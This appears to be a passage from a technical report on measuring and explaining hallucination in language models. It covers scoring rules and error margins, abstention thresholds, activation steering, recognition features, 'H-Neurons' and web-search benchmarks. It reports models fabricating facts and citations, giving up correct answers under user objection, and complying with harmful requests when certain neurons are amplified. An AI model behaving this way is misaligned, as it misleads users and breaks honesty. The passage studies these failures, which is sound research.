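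More seriously, the DCS can reward overconfidence. Suppose a model estimates that one option has a 70% chance of being correct and another has a 30% chance. If it reports those probabilities, it scores 0.4 when the first option is correct and −0.4 when the second is, so its expected score is 0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4, or 0.16. If it instead reports 100% for the first option, its expected score is 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.40. Burns accepts that the DCS is not a proper scoring rule, meaning a rule under which honest probabilities earn the highest expected score. He argues that its purpose is to reward trustworthy behaviour, and that calibrated probabilities are a separate goal. But training a model to maximise the DCS would teach it to report certainty whenever it was more than 50% sure, so the score seems more useful for describing existing models than as a training target.

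### How precise the result is

Even with perfect grading, a score from a limited number of questions is only an estimate. If the questions are independent and a share *s* of *n* responses are hallucinations, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √[*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*].

For a rate of 30% from 400 responses, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/400), or about 4.5 percentage points either way. The true rate could plausibly be from 25.5% to 34.5%. Halving the margin would take four times as many responses.

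For the hallucination rate, *n* is the number of responses that weren't correct, so a given test measures the rate less precisely when a model answers more questions correctly. If a model answers 240 of 400 questions correctly, a hallucination rate of 30% is calculated from only the other 160, and the margin of error grows to about 7 points.

The net score needs a different formula, because each question contributes 1, 0 or −1. If *C* and *I* are the shares of correct and incorrect responses, its margin in points is

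196 × √{[*C* + *I* − (*C* − *I*)²]/*n*}.

Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score in Jackson and colleagues' original test, at 4.8, with 36% of its answers correct. The margin of error for this score is about 2 points with 6,000 questions. It would be about 6.5 points with only the 600 questions that the company made public.

These formulas understate the uncertainty in a score if the questions resemble each other. The original SimpleQA includes 119 questions about when various Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that guesses on one of them will probably guess on most of the others, so together they provide much less information than 119 unrelated questions would. SimpleQA Verified removes most of this repetition.

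Comparing two models on the same questions can give a more precise result than testing them on separate sets. Suppose one model is wrong on 120 of 400 questions and another on 100, a difference of 5 points. With separate sets of questions, the margin of error on this difference would be about 6 points, and the difference could easily be due to chance. If the models instead answered the same questions and both got 80 of them wrong, they differ on only 60 questions, 40 that only the first got wrong and 20 that only the second got wrong. The margin of error falls to about 4 points, which makes the difference harder to attribute to chance. Publishing the grade for each question lets others make this calculation.

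#### Running the test again

Repeating a test shows how much the score changes when the questions stay the same. Jackson and colleagues ran theirs ten times on a sample of models and found a standard deviation below 0.005, so they use a single run for the published scores. They don't state the scale, but it is presumably −1 to 1, because changing one answer from correct to wrong would move a score out of 100 by 0.03, more than the whole reported deviation. On that reading, the standard deviation is less than half a point out of 100. For a model like Claude 4.1 Opus, the uncertainty from the choice of questions is about twice as large as the variation between runs.

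A total score can stay the same while individual answers change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, looked at individual answers in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*. Its researchers asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the responses by hand on five criteria, including consistency over time. The questions ranged from simple facts to rules on voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The chatbots often gave reliable answers, but some answers changed from day to day.

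TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. In one of its examples, the chatbots were asked when England last won a major football trophy. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, but several of them answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. A test run on a single day would have marked the same chatbot right or wrong depending on the day.

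Changes like this may occur because the model chooses its words at random, its provider has updated it, or it has found different web pages. Not every error was a hallucination. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had replaced him in July. Older data may have supported that answer well, as with the Tokyo answer about the Olympics.

Repeating the same 22 questions every day can't make up for having so few, so a tester with a limited budget could ask many questions once and repeat a random subset on different days.

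### What to report

The four counts are the most useful figures to publish, because readers can use them to compute any of the scores above and apply their own penalty for wrong answers. The table gives a minimum set of figures for an invented test of 400 questions.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct / partially correct / wrong / abstained | 160 / 12 / 84 / 144 |
| Coverage | 64% |
| Accuracy | 40% ± 5 points |
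| Accuracy when told to guess | 46% ± 5 points |
| Hallucination rate | 35% ± 6 points, from 240 responses |
| Wrong answers as a share of attempts | 33% ± 6 points |
| Net score, with the penalty used | 19 ± 7 points, one point per wrong answer |
| Grader's errors, checked by people for each model | Rejected 6% of correct answers and accepted 3% of wrong ones |
| Repeat runs | 5 runs on different days, with the range of each score |
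| Conditions | Model version, dates, full prompt, temperature, tools, version of the question set |

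## Finding the answering threshold and what sets it

The earlier estimate of 77% for GPT-4o's answering threshold comes from a four-phase experiment in which Kumaran and colleagues measured the threshold and then tried to change it. They report results mainly for GPT-4o, but repeated parts of the experiment on Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B.

### Measuring confidence before offering a way out

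In the first phase, the model had no option to abstain. The researchers turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer and three wrong ones of varying plausibility. For example, the options for a question about a 2010 science award were Linus Pauling, two less famous names and "Golden Gate". The model replied with a number from 1 to 4, and its confidence was the probability it gave to that number. An option to abstain would have taken some of the probability, so the score would have reflected the model's caution as well as its confidence.

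The raw probabilities were too extreme, so the researchers divided the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before converting them to probabilities. They chose the constant that gave the lowest calibration error on a separate set of 1,000 questions. For GPT-4o it was 4.1. Any threshold from this experiment refers to the rescaled confidence. If only two options have non-negligible probability, a rescaled confidence of 77% corresponds to a raw probability of about 99%.

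GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right in the first phase. In the second phase, the same questions had a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o then got 30.0% right and 13.4% wrong, and abstained on 56.6%.

The full form of the logistic curve given earlier predicts abstention in the second phase from confidence in the first and from how easy the question is:

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁*c* + β₂*d*))

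Here *c* is the confidence and *d* is how often GPT-4o got the question right in 20 runs with the options in different orders. The model is equally likely to answer or abstain when the expression in brackets is zero, which happens at

*T* = −(β₀ + β₂*d*) / β₁.

The researchers call this the indifference point. They call τ = 1/|β₁| the policy temperature, which is unrelated to sampling temperature. With a β₁ of −4.87, τ is about 20 percentage points. Near the indifference point, a 10-point increase in confidence makes GPT-4o about 12 points less likely to abstain.

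Kumaran and colleagues put GPT-4o's indifference point at about 77%, but their published coefficients cast doubt on this figure. The regression that uses confidence alone has a β₀ of 2.746, which gives an indifference point of 2.746/4.871, or 56%. Adding other predictors that hardly affect abstention shouldn't move it by 20 points. At a confidence of 64%, about GPT-4o's average accuracy, an indifference point of 56% implies that the model would abstain 41% of the time, and one of 77% implies 66%. The observed rate was between these, at 56.6%. It seems safer to conclude that GPT-4o needed fairly high confidence to answer under this prompt than to rely on the exact number.

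#### Does confidence explain the abstentions?

A model could also decline questions because they look difficult or concern an unfamiliar topic, rather than because its confidence is low. The researchers therefore tried to predict abstention from the difficulty score, from how closely Wikipedia articles matched the question, and from numerical summaries of the question's wording and subject. Confidence predicted abstention much better than any of these. When they put all the predictors in one regression, the standardised effect of confidence was about ten times as large as that of any other predictor.

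Confidence was the best predictor tested, but it left most of the variation unexplained, with a pseudo-R² (a rough analogue of the share of variance explained) of 0.106. GPT-4o's abstentions weren't very selective. Its accuracy on the questions it answered when it could abstain was 69.1%, only about 5 points higher than when it had to answer everything. If its answers stayed the same between phases, it abstained on about 53% of the questions it would have got right and 63% of those it would have got wrong.

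This is hard to reconcile with the AUROC of 0.90 that Kumaran and colleagues report for GPT-4o's confidence. If its confidence discriminates that well and follows the usual bell curves, GPT-4o should be more than 90% accurate when it answers only the 43% of questions it is most confident about. A soft threshold would explain part of the gap. The AUROC may also be too high for these questions, since the researchers report Gemma's as 0.81 in one analysis and 0.62 in another.

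Token probabilities may also miss some of what the model uses to decide whether to answer. The researchers separately showed each model its own first-phase answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities did, and the two measures correlated at only about 0.3 to 0.4. But in all four models, each measure helped predict abstention even after the researchers controlled for the other. A threshold estimated from one measure of confidence is therefore likely to differ from one estimated from another.

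### Steering Gemma's confidence

A correlation between confidence and abstention doesn't show that one causes the other, so in the third phase Kumaran and colleagues changed a model's internal activations directly. They used Gemma 3 27B because GPT-4o's activations aren't available to outsiders. They chose 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with a wide margin between its best answer and the abstention option and 25 with a narrow one. They averaged Gemma's activations over each group just before it replied, and subtracted one average from the other. They could then add the resulting vector to Gemma's activations on new questions to make it act more confident, or subtract it to make it act less confident.

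On 500 new questions, Gemma abstained 28.2% of the time without steering. The strongest steering towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. These two figures average the results from steering at each of layers 30 to 40. Accuracy on the questions it attempted changed much less, from 59.2% with low-confidence steering to 53.7% with high-confidence steering. Between the same two conditions, wrong answers per 100 questions rose from about 14 to 43, and the hallucination rate rose from about 17% to 86%. The model's stored knowledge was the same throughout, so this is strong evidence that something inside a model can change its readiness to answer.

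It is less clear whether the vector changed Gemma's confidence or its threshold. The researchers used mediation analysis, which divides an effect among the routes it might take. They attribute 67.1% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstention option to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that links confidence to abstention. They conclude that steering works mainly through confidence.

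But Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the abstention option had the highest probability. Shifting probability away from that option is therefore nearly the same as abstaining less, so it's not surprising that this shift accounts for most of the effect. The vector also came from groups that differed in their average probability of abstaining, which was 12% in the wide-margin group and 27% in the narrow-margin group. A clearer test would apply the same vector to the first-phase questions, which have no abstention option. If Gemma's confidence in its answers barely changed there, the vector would mostly be moving the threshold.

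### Telling a model which threshold to use

In the fourth phase, the researchers stated the threshold in the prompt. They told the model to privately estimate the probability that its answer was correct, to give the answer if the estimate was above *T*%, and otherwise to choose option 5, which meant asking a better-informed model for advice. They repeated all 1,000 questions with *T* set to each multiple of 10 from 0 to 100.

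GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but it didn't follow the instruction closely. A calibrated model that followed it exactly would switch from answering to abstaining when *T* reached its confidence. For GPT-4o, the fitted switching point was approximately

*T* = 1.80 × confidence − 97.6,

with both in percentage points.

| GPT-4o's confidence | Stated threshold at which it abstained half the time |
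|---|---|
| 60% | 10% |
| 70% | 28% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 100% | 82% |

GPT-4o was thus much more cautious than the prompt required, especially at low confidence. The equation implies that when its confidence was below about 54%, it would usually abstain even if told to answer whenever it was more than 0% confident. It also switched from answering to abstaining very gradually as the stated threshold rose, with a policy temperature of 31 points. At a confidence of 80%, GPT-4o would abstain about 20% of the time with a stated threshold of 3%, and 80% of the time with a stated threshold of 89%.

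A user who sets a threshold of 90% presumably wants answers that are right at least 90% of the time. GPT-4o's accuracy on attempted questions rose by only about 1 percentage point for each 10-point increase in the threshold, so the instruction reduced the number of answers far more than it improved their accuracy.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that the stated threshold changes the model's decision rule but not its underlying confidence. Their evidence is that first-phase confidence kept its predictive power at every threshold. However, they measured that confidence before the model saw any threshold, so the instruction couldn't have changed it. In the fourth phase, abstention correlated strongly with the model's probabilities at that moment (−0.91) and only weakly with the stated threshold (0.11). The researchers interpret those later probabilities as the result of the decision, but the instruction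 might also have changed the model's confidence.

The other models responded differently. The equation's coefficient on confidence was 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. It would be 1 for a model that weighted its own confidence and the stated threshold equally.

#### How far the results extend

The prompts strongly affected the results of this experiment. Besides urging caution, the second-phase prompt included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one. Choosing option 5 may therefore have been a false claim that none of the answers was right rather than an admission of ignorance.

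Models also differed greatly in how often they abstained when given the same prompts. In the second phase, the four main models abstained on between 27% and 82% of the questions. A fifth, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4%, and the researchers left it out of their analysis. This is understandable, since a regression needs some abstentions to predict, but it means that the finding that confidence governed abstention in every model does not cover the one that most resembled a habitual guesser.

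Gemma needed a different prompt in the fourth phase. With the original wording, it abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions until the stated threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases and chose one that made Gemma abstain on every question when the threshold was 100%. Seven of the 20 made it abstain less than 80% of the time at that threshold. Gemma can evidently follow a threshold under some wordings, but a user who tried only one wording might conclude that it can't.

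GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Gemma 3 from 2025, and the models had to answer without reasoning first. Current models usually reason before they answer, which may raise or lower their confidence. Researchers can still apply the method to them by measuring confidence with no option to abstain, allowing abstention in a second run and fitting the curve, preferably with several prompts.

### Recognising a name without knowing the facts

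The four phases start from the model's existing confidence. For open questions, part of that confidence may come from familiarity with the subject, whether or not the model has learned the particular fact.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced a mechanism of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They broke the model's activations down into features, which are patterns of activity that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and mapped how these features strengthen or weaken each other. One group of features, active by default when a user asks the assistant a question, leads the model to say that it can't answer. A second group becomes active when the model recognises the subject, and suppresses the first.

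When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, the recognition features suppressed the default response and Claude answered "basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, a name they had made up, the default response stayed active and Claude replied that it couldn't find a record of him. They then switched on the recognition features artificially while asking about Batkin, and Claude answered that he plays chess.

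The same thing can happen without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write, although the prompt allowed it to answer "Unknown". When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who has also published papers, it answered "Unknown". The likely explanation is that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal, so Claude gave a plausible answer even though it couldn't recall any of his papers.

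In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They sorted sports players, films, songs and cities by whether the model could recall facts about them. Some features were active for entities the model knew, and others for entities it didn't know, across all four types. When they activated a known-entity feature in the chat version of the model, it invented facts about entities it didn't know, while activating an unknown-entity feature made it decline questions about entities it knew. They had found these features in the base model, before it was trained to act as an assistant, which suggests that chat training used a distinction the model could already make.

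Both teams changed the features and saw the answers change, which is better evidence than a correlation. But neither study shows what share of hallucinations arises this way. The Anthropic team says its method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts it tried. The models are also small or old by current standards.

The mechanism would explain why models fabricated more about niche facts than about invented subjects in HalluHard. An invented name leaves the default refusal in place, while a niche fact often concerns a subject that the model recognises. To test for this in a new model, a researcher could ask about known and unknown facts for both famous and obscure people. If the model gives more wrong answers about unknown facts when the person is famous, and its guesses are equally likely to be right for both groups, recognising the name is probably lowering the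 amount of evidence the model needs before it answers.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

Some researchers have looked for the source of hallucination in individual neurons, the basic units of a model's feed-forward layers. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) report that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons are enough to predict whether its answer will be a hallucination.

They collected equal numbers of correct and wrong answers to TriviaQA questions and measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model produced the answer. They then trained a classifier on these measurements to tell wrong answers from correct ones, with a penalty that set the weight of most neurons to zero. They call the neurons with positive weights, which contributed more to wrong answers, H-Neurons. In the six models they tested, between 1 and 35 of every 100,000 neurons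 were H-Neurons.

The classifiers identified 70% to 84% of new TriviaQA answers correctly, compared with 56% to 68% for classifiers that used the same number of random neurons. The classifiers also worked on questions about invented subjects for most of the models. Accuracy on these questions was 96.7% for Llama-3.3-70B but 43.1% for Llama-3.1-8B, below the 50.6% from random neurons.

Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activity of the H-Neurons by factors from 0 to 3 and measured how often the models accepted a false premise (for example, that cats have feathers), followed misleading text in the prompt, gave up a correct answer when the user objected, or complied with a harmful request. All four behaviours generally became more common as the activity increased, though not steadily in every model. The researchers conclude that the neurons control over-compliance, a tendency to give users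 what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety. On this view, a model invents an answer because the user expects one.

The four tests don't measure hallucination very directly. The test for accepting a false premise comes closest. Following misleading text in the prompt isn't hallucination by the definition used here, and complying with a harmful request may involve no false claim at all.

#### Two tests that found little control

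Vaddi and Vaddi (April 2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, repeated the procedure with five models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgment and computer code. Classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 in the domain they were trained on, but only 0.563 in the others. Some were systematically wrong in a new domain. One classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgment, so the neurons that predicted errors in code predicted correct answers in moral judgment.

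The selected neurons also depended partly on chance. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a classifier with a different random seed, on average 47% of the neurons that either version selected were selected by both. This makes it doubtful that a model has one definite set of hallucination neurons.

They then switched the neurons off in three of the models. The share of wrong answers rose by 0.19 percentage points, well within what chance would produce. Tripling the neurons' activity made almost no difference either.

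In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result in July with medical questions. They tested three medical models and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four datasets. A simple classifier trained on one layer's activations distinguished hallucinated answers from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86. Carefully selecting neurons helped only when the classifier used fewer than about 50 of them. In BioMistral-7B, the best classifier scored 0.808 and one that used 500 random neurons scored 0.807.

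Part of the signal they detected may come from differences between the datasets rather than from hallucination. They calculated these scores on all four datasets together, and the datasets differed greatly in difficulty. Meditron-7B was wrong on 74% of one set of medical exam questions and on 5% of a set of questions about research papers, so a classifier that only recognised the dataset would score well. Within the two exam datasets, Meditron's AUROC was only 0.61 and 0.58, compared with 0.80 overall. Llama's was 0.86 and 0.79, so its signal is harder to explain this way.

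Changing the most predictive neurons altered the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random ones. The difference could easily be due to chance, and stronger interventions didn't make the answers more or less accurate. None of the 16 combinations of model and dataset showed a significant benefit from targeting the predictive neurons. Some of these comparisons included fewer than 50 hallucinated answers and may have been too small to detect a real effect, but the larger ones showed no advantage either.

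#### Why the results may not conflict

Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that their result and the original one from Gao and colleagues may both be right, because the two studies measured different behaviour. Gao and colleagues changed how readily models complied, while Vaddi and Vaddi measured whether answers were correct. Both follow-up studies also suggest that the tendency to hallucinate is spread over many neurons with overlapping roles, so changing a few of them has little effect even if their activity is a good indicator of hallucination.

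The design of the follow-ups supports the first explanation. Most of their questions were multiple-choice or had a fixed set of answers, and a model that has to pick one can become more accurate only by knowing more or by using its knowledge better. Switching off neurons that make a model more likely to answer wouldn't supply a missing fact. It might make the model abstain, but Vaddi and Vaddi counted any answer that didn't match the reference as a hallucination, so abstaining wouldn't have lowered the hallucination rate they measured.

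In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment on Gemma, steering changed the abstention rate by 59.5 points but accuracy on attempted questions by only 5.5. If they had measured accuracy alone, the intervention would have seemed weak. The intervention also acted on a direction in the model's overall activations rather than on a few neurons, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was responsible.

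None of these three neuron studies ran the test that would show whether H-Neurons set the answering threshold or help a model recognise what it doesn't know. The test is to scale the H-Neurons while a model answers a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions, with abstention allowed, and count the abstentions on each kind. In the first case, suppressing the neurons should increase abstention on both kinds. In the second, scaling them should change how well the model's abstentions separate the two kinds. Scaling the same number of random neurons would show whether any large disturbance has the same effect.

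### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 and included hallucination among the traits they studied. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) applied the method to 53 traits in two open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

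To extract a hallucination vector, a researcher gives a model a set of questions that invite invention. One of the questions in this study asks for the main points of Einstein's unpublished paper on telepathy. The model answers under one system prompt that tells it to show the trait and another that tells it not to. The vector at a given layer is the difference between the average activations in the two sets of responses:

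**v** = mean(**h**, with the trait) − mean(**h**, without the trait)

Here **h** is the activation at that layer, averaged over the tokens of a response. The researcher then removes the special system prompt and adds α**v** to the activations as the model generates new answers, where α is the steering strength. Zeng and colleagues used strengths from 0 to 2.5.

Another language model scores each response from 0 to 100 for how strongly it shows the trait. Zeng and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as the judge. In their description, a response scores high for hallucination if it contains plausible-sounding content that is false or unsupported, and low if it expresses uncertainty and abstains when the evidence is insufficient.

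Steering Qwen3-8B at the greatest strength raised its average hallucination score by 38.57 points compared with no steering, averaged over the steered layers. This was the fourth-largest increase of the 53 traits, after hyperbole, impoliteness and rigid adherence to protocol. Steering also increased hallucination in gpt-oss-20b, though hallucination wasn't among that model's five most responsive traits. Hallucination scores varied especially widely between prompts, so the average increase doesn't mean that every answer became somewhat more fabricated.

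#### What the score measures

A trait score of 40 is an average, not a hallucination rate of 40%. The judge might have given 100 to two fifths of the responses and 0 to the rest, which would mean that the model fabricated some answers completely. Or it might have given 40 to every response, which might mean that the model hedged or added a few doubtful details throughout. Publishing the distribution of scores would let readers tell these cases apart.

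The judge also has no reference answer. It can detect that a summary of Einstein's telepathy paper is invented, because the question makes this fairly obvious, but it may accept a wrong date that sounds plausible. It may also give a true answer a high score because the tone is confident. SimpleQA's graders, by contrast, can identify a wrong date but largely ignore how firmly the model states it. The trait score may therefore measure how firmly a model asserts something better than it measures how often the model is wrong.

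The way the vector is made is also a problem, because the responses that show the trait come from a model that has been told to hallucinate. Some of the difference may therefore reflect following an instruction to make things up, or an elaborate and confident style, which may differ from what happens when a model guesses without being told to. Zeng and colleagues also didn't compare the vector with random vectors of the same size, and they acknowledge that such controls would be needed to separate the effect of the trait from the effect of disturbing the model. Their judge gave patterns of scores similar to GPT-4.1-mini's on three traits, including hallucination, but this agreement doesn't show that either judge is right about the facts.

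A higher score under steering therefore shows that steering can make a model's responses look more like hallucination. To test whether steering lowered the model's answering threshold, a researcher could give it a mix of questions with known answers and unanswerable ones, and allow it to abstain. A lower threshold should make the steered model answer more of both kinds. If accuracy also fell sharply on questions the model normally answers correctly, the vector would be damaging its use of what it knows as well as changing how readily it guesses.

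## Testing how conditions change the tendency

Users can change the conditions in which a model answers by turning on web search, asking follow-up questions, insisting on an answer or leaving out a detail. To measure how much such a change affects how often the model hallucinates, a researcher can ask the same model the same questions with and without the change.

### The same questions under each condition

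If a tester asks the same questions under each condition, differences in difficulty between questions can't explain the result. The tester should change only one factor at a time. If they turn on web search and also add a request for sources, either could be responsible for a change in the result.

Suppose a change in conditions cuts a model's wrong answers from 40 to 20 per 100 questions. The table shows two invented examples of how this could happen.

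| Condition | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Correct when told to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50 | 40 | 10 | 52 |
| Change A | 43 | 20 | 37 | 52 |
| Change B | 70 | 20 | 10 | 72 |

Change A made the model more cautious. It abstained more often and gave 7 fewer correct answers, but it could still answer as many questions as before when pushed to answer. Change B gave the model better evidence. A report that gave only the number of wrong answers would show no difference between the two changes.

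The last column comes from an extra run under each condition in which the model is told to make its best guess, an instruction like the one Kalai and colleagues added to their SimpleQA rerun. If this figure stays the same across conditions, the change in conditions probably affected the model's readiness to answer rather than what it could answer. The set should also include unanswerable questions, where greater caution can't reduce the number of correct answers.

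Answers also change between identical runs. The tester should therefore run the original condition twice and count how many answers change. Each question should go in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

### Web search

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of web search on long answers. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the model's first two answers, a second language model writes a follow-up question based on the conversation, so each conversation has three turns.

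The prompt tells the model to cite sources for its factual claims. A grading model then extracts the claims from each answer, searches the web and reads the cited sources, including PDFs. It checks separately whether each source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. For example, a model might cite Wei and colleagues' paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge. The paper exists, but SimpleQA requires answers that don't change over time, so the claim fails the second check.

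Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the grader marks a whole programming response as a hallucination if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. To save money, Fan and colleagues judged conversations from only 100 opening questions in each of the other three fields, with up to five claims per answer. They judged at most 1,500 claims in each of those fields and 600 programming responses.

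| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search | GPT-5.2 thinking | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research questions | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

The effect of search varied widely between fields, which the averages don't show. Search greatly reduced hallucinations about research and medicine for both models, but it didn't help GPT-5.2 with legal cases or Claude with programming. The small increases in those two cells could be due to chance. The averages also combine a share of claims with a share of responses, so they have no simple meaning.

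None of these figures is a hallucination rate in the sense used here, because they don't account for abstentions. They also don't measure how many claims are false, since a true statement with a faulty citation counts as a hallucination. Under the grading instructions, a reference fails if any detail is wrong, such as the year, and a claim fails if the source supports only part of it. Search gives a model the exact details of its sources, so it would lower these figures even if the claims were no more likely to be true.

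For research questions, Fan and colleagues report reference failures and content failures separately. Search cut Claude's reference failures from 38.6% of claims to 7.0%, and its content failures from 83.9% to 29.5%. The two overlap because a source that doesn't exist can't support a claim. Subtracting the reference failure rate from the overall rate gives the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them.

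| Model | Faulty reference | Real source, unsupported claim | Passed both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 16.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 47.4% |

With search, GPT-5.2 cited far fewer faulty references but attributed unsupported claims to real papers about as often as without it. Claude made that second kind of error half as often when it could search. Fan and colleagues point out that the models couldn't open PDFs from the links they retrieved, and that GPT retrieved research papers more often while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources. Claude may have done better partly because it chose sources it could read.

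The grader is less reliable on the second check. On about 120 claims from 10 answers, it agreed with the consensus of two people on 97.0% of the references but only 87.9% of the judgments about support. It makes too few errors to explain a 54-point fall, but they could matter for smaller differences.

### Later turns in a conversation

In law, research and medicine, hallucinations became more common as the conversation went on. Fan and colleagues attribute this to models building on their own earlier mistakes. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without reasoning later repeated 34 of its 166 incorrect references from the first turn (about 20%), and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (about 4%).

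This shows that errors carry over, but repeated references alone can explain little of any rise in Claude's case. The questions also change from turn to turn. The instructions for writing legal follow-ups call for specific questions about precedents, cases or principles, which may require more obscure facts than the opening question did. In programming, the trend was the opposite. Fan and colleagues explain that those conversations start with broad requests and narrow to fixing a particular function, which leaves less room for invention.

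The changing questions also complicate the comparison of models with and without search. The follow-up questions depend on the model's answers, so only the opening question is certain to be the same under both conditions. A stricter test would fix all three questions in advance, but the conversations would be less natural.

### Model size and reasoning effort

Larger models from the same company hallucinated less in HalluHard. The average rate fell from 85.1% for GPT-5-nano to 75.9% for GPT-5-mini and 71.8% for GPT-5, and from 79.5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 65.6% for Sonnet 4.5 and 60.0% for Opus 4.5. A tester can't change a model's size without also changing what it knows, so these figures can't show that larger models are more reluctant to guess.

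Reasoning effort is easier to isolate, because the same model can run at several settings. Fan and colleagues tried this on the legal questions.

| Model | Effort | Hallucinated claims | Claims judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | None | 46.4% | 1,267 |
| GPT-5.2 | Low | 28.8% | 1,449 |
| GPT-5.2 | Medium | 33.5% | 1,472 |
| GPT-5.2 | High | 25.7% | 1,477 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Low | 46.2% | 1,184 |
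| Claude Opus 4.5 | Medium | 44.7% | 1,389 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | High | 44.8% | 1,454 |

Some reasoning helped GPT-5.2 a great deal, but adding more had no consistent effect. The claims come from only 100 opening questions, and claims in the same conversation probably tend to pass or fail together, so the differences between low, medium and high effort are less certain than they would be if the claims were independent.

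Between low and high effort, the share of Claude's claims that were hallucinated barely changed, but the number the grader found rose from about 547 to about 651 because Claude made more checkable claims. These counts understate the increase because the grader took at most five claims from each answer. The share alone therefore doesn't show how many errors to expect in an answer.

Reasoning made no clear difference for DeepSeek-V3.2, with averages of 75.8% without it and 76.8% with it. *HalluWorld* (2026), which compares models' output with a reference model of a world, suggests a small benefit for newer Claude models. On its hardest items, what appears to be the thinking mode lowered the average rate from 19.5% to 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 20.0% to 17.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Opus did worse with it on 3 of the 12 groups of items, so the average gain of about 2 points is a poor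 guide to its effect on any one task.

Temperature had almost no effect in HalluHard. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 60.0% at temperature 0 and 59.6% at temperature 1.

### Niche facts and invented ones

The earlier finding that models fabricate more about niche facts than about invented ones comes from a controlled experiment in HalluHard with 350 short questions. For artworks and research papers, Fan and colleagues used the same question templates for real but little-known items and for made-up ones. For example, they asked models for the dimensions of a real painting by a lesser-known artist and for the gallery that represents a work that doesn't exist.

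HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* describes niche facts as a "dangerous middle zone" in which a question seems answerable and the model fills in the most likely details. Guessing about a real item may also be more reasonable, because the guess could be right. With 50 questions of each kind, the experiment can detect a large gap but not small differences between fields.

GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning than without it, mainly on the niche questions, while the DeepSeek models tended to abstain less with reasoning.

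### Questions with a missing detail

*Wrong with Confidence* comes closer to the strict design, with 142 paired questions. In one pair, a question about which tribe Geronimo was a chief of becomes "Of which tribe was this chief?" when his name is omitted. Five open-weight models answered both versions of each question at temperature 0, with a system prompt instruction to be accurate and concise. The models were Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3-Next-80B and Nemotron 3 Super.

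| Version | Correct | Wrong | Asked for clarification or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 59.9% | 38.5% | 1.7% |
| Detail missing | 31.8% | 34.5% | 33.7% |

This change looks different under three common measures. Wrong answers fell slightly as a share of all questions but rose from 39.1% to 52.0% of attempted answers. The hallucination rate, which leaves out correct answers, fell from about 96% to 51%. All three results are correct, and they differ because the models abstained more often but guessed less accurately when the detail was missing. With complete questions, they almost never abstained, even when they didn't know the answer. With the detail missing, they asked about it a third of the time and otherwise guessed.

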